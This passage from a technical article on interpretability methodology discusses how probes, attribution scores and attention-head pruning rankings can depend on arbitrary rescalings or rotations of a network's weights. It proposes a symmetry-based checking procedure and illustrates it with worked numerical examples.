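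Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to check directly, because even a black-and-white image of 10 × 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, or about 10³⁰. The second requirement is meant to help by replacing the image with a short summary that contains everything relevant to the output. They also accept that predicting a model's outputs isn't the same as understanding how it works inside.

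All exact rewrites of a network give the same outputs, so the first requirement can't distinguish them. This is a serious limitation for the problem of conventions, because we can't use the requirement to tell whether a claim such as "unit 12 detects edges" describes the computation or the way someone wrote it down.

#### Causal claims and equivalence classes

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) start from the evidence instead. They want researchers to specify exactly which quantity they are estimating, which interventions could reveal it, and which hypotheses can't be distinguished using the available evidence (the equivalence class).

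One example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If some activations predict refusals, they contain information about refusal, but the model might not use it. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal under the tested conditions, but other mechanisms may affect it too. A claim about what would have made the model refuse a particular request that it granted is stronger still, and it holds only for that request unless we know more about the model's structure.

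In this framework, one only needs to say how far the evidence narrows down the possible explanations, even if more than one remains. Joshi and colleagues cite a kind of autoencoder that provably recovers concepts up to their order and scale if the concepts vary in the right way in the data. If sentiment and topic always change together, however, no amount of such data will separate them.

The list of interventions needs the same care as the list of hypotheses, because an intervention can depend on conventions too. Suppose we either rescale a ReLU unit's activation or shift it by a constant, and compensate in the next layer. Applying the same instruction to the old and new versions then has the following results:

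| Instruction | Same effect after rescaling? | Same effect after a shift? |
|---|---|---|
| Set the activation to 5 | no | no |
| Set it to 0 | yes | no |
| Double it | yes | no |
| Add 5 | no | yes |
| Replace it with its average | yes | yes |
| Replace it with its value on another input | yes | yes |

After a rotation, even the last two can give different results if we apply them to a single coordinate. Their results stay the same if we apply them to the whole vector or rotate the chosen direction along with the network.

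#### Deriving a probe from the allowed changes

Lee and Kondor work out how a language model's final hidden states can change while its token scores stay the same. They compare two models that give identical scores to every token, each using a linear readout to turn its hidden states into scores. If the states span the whole space and the readout matrices have full rank, an invertible matrix turns one model's states into the other's. If the readouts have biases, the states can also differ by a constant shift. The allowed changes are therefore all maps of the form x → Ax + b, with A invertible.

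A probe is a simple function of the hidden state, used to detect some property. Lee and Kondor require that if a family of probes contains a function, it also contains every version of that function after an allowed change. They also require that a finite number of the family's functions can be combined to give all the others, because with a larger family the probe could learn the task by itself.

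These requirements leave only polynomials up to some fixed degree, as one-dimensional examples suggest. Shifting sin x always gives a combination of sin x and cos x, but rescaling x gives sin 2x, sin 3x and so on, and no finite list of functions can be combined to give them all. The same is true of ReLU, because each shift puts its kink in a new place. Shifting or rescaling x² always gives a combination of x², x and 1.

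Most researchers use linear probes, which are polynomials of degree 1. A probe of degree 2 can be kept simple by limiting the number of products of linear functions it uses, because a product of two linear functions remains one under any linear change of coordinates. The number of terms, however, depends on the coordinates, since a 45-degree rotation turns the single term xy into (u² − v²)/2, which has two. On a task about grammatical agreement, a probe using one product of linear functions improved on linear probes by 16.8 to 20 percentage points of AUROC in Pythia models of several sizes.

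The result applies to the final layer, where the readout is linear. It covers which probes are available but not which one training selects. Many people train probes with a penalty on squared weights. In the earlier example, tripling one coordinate changed a probe's weights from (1, 1) to (1/3, 1), which lowers this penalty from 2 to 1.11. Training with the penalty can therefore select a different probe after rescaling, even though an equivalent of the original is still available.

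### Can invariance discard real evidence?

Adam and ReLU favor particular directions, so a method that treats all bases alike can miss structure such as the small circuits of neurons that Arora and colleagues found. The Interaction Basis has this problem in ReLU layers, because it gives the same result under every invertible change of coordinates, including those that ReLU doesn't allow.

Arbitrary rescalings may also be far from what training produces. Kim measured the paired matrices in eight public models and found that balancing them takes rescaling factors of only 0.837 to 1.077. Arguably, a score that fails after a tenfold rescaling might still work well on every model people use.

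Kim replies that engineers do rescale and rotate finished models, for example to store the weights with fewer digits, and may then apply a gradient-based score to the result. Kim adds that small rescalings can be enough to cause problems. In one test with mild rescaling factors, two versions of the same model led to different choices of attention heads to remove, and the resulting accuracies differed by almost 18 percentage points.

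Researchers can still use the basis that training used by treating it as part of the data. Suppose we know which axes Adam used for the residual stream. Rotating the model by R also rotates those axes by R, so a method that takes the axes as an explicit input gives the same answer for both versions. The method uses the evidence from training without depending on how the finished weights are written. Integrated gradients stays consistent in the same way when the baseline shifts with the input.

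The claim then concerns this model and its training history. As Yao and colleagues argue, generalizing it requires evidence from other training runs, which rewriting the finished weights can't provide.

### A checking procedure

A claim about the function a model computes should survive every exact rewrite, and researchers can test this without knowing the right explanation:

1. State the claim and the score that supports it.
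2. List the exact symmetries of the architecture, including the restrictions that normalization, biases and position encodings impose.
3. Apply random ones, both mild and strong.
4. Confirm that the outputs are equal within numerical error.
5. Rerun the whole method, including any training it involves, and translate its result back if the claim refers to particular directions.
6. Rerun the method on the original model with new random seeds.
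7. Report how much the result varies in both cases.

Without the fourth step, a difference in the scores could come from a mistake in the rewrite. The sixth step is needed because ordinary randomness could otherwise look like dependence on a convention, which is why Karasan compared rotations with reshuffling.

#### A score that fails

Consider a network with two hidden units and independent standard Gaussian inputs:

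f = ReLU(3x1) + 4·ReLU(x2)

Someone ranks the units by their average activation over 100 random inputs and claims that the first unit contributes more to the output. The expected averages are 1.20 and 0.40, and they typically vary by 0.18 and 0.06 between samples. The ranking almost never changes, so the result looks reliable by the usual test of repeating the measurement.

The exact symmetries here are reordering and positive rescaling. Suppose we multiply each unit's activation by a random factor, drawn log-uniformly between 0.1 and 10, and divide its outgoing weight by the same factor. The outputs stay the same, but the ranking reverses whenever the second unit's factor is more than three times the first's. This happens in 29% of cases, so the claim depends on how the units are scaled.

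Multiplying each average activation by the outgoing weight fixes this. The expected scores are then 1.20 and 1.60 in every version of the network, so the second unit contributes more and the original claim was wrong. The new score is less certain than the old one seemed, because sampling noise reverses the ranking about 9% of the time with 100 inputs, though practically never with 10,000.

#### The same check on attention heads

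Kim's study applies nearly the same procedure to a score that people use to decide which attention heads to remove. The score is the size of the loss gradient with respect to a head's weights. Multiplying the queries by c and dividing the keys by c divides the query gradient by c and multiplies the key gradient by c. Suppose the query and key gradients have sizes 3 and 4 for one head, and 2 and 2 for another. Their scores are √(3² + 4²) = 5 and √(2² + 2²) = 2.8. Rescaling only the second head with c = 3 changes its gradient sizes to 0.67 and 6 and raises its score to 6.0, above the first head's. Kim proves that choosing a suitable c for each head can produce any ranking of the heads, as long as none of these gradients is zero.

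In 66 tests on single layers of language classifiers, none of the predictions changed, but in the median test only one of the three top-ranked heads stayed in the top three. Numerical error matters because in one test on larger language models, rounding alone changed about one in 2,000 predicted next tokens.

In the most extreme case, Kim used the score to choose 22 heads to remove from each of two versions of a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The two versions had made identical predictions, and their lists of heads differed in only four places. After the removal, one version was right 94.84% of the time and the other 50.92%, which is close to guessing.

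Three alternatives selected the same top three heads in all 66 tests: balancing the weights first, multiplying the size of each gradient by the size of its weights, and measuring how much deleting a head changes the output. Balancing also made the lists of heads to remove identical across whole models, but removing those heads could still harm the model's accuracy.
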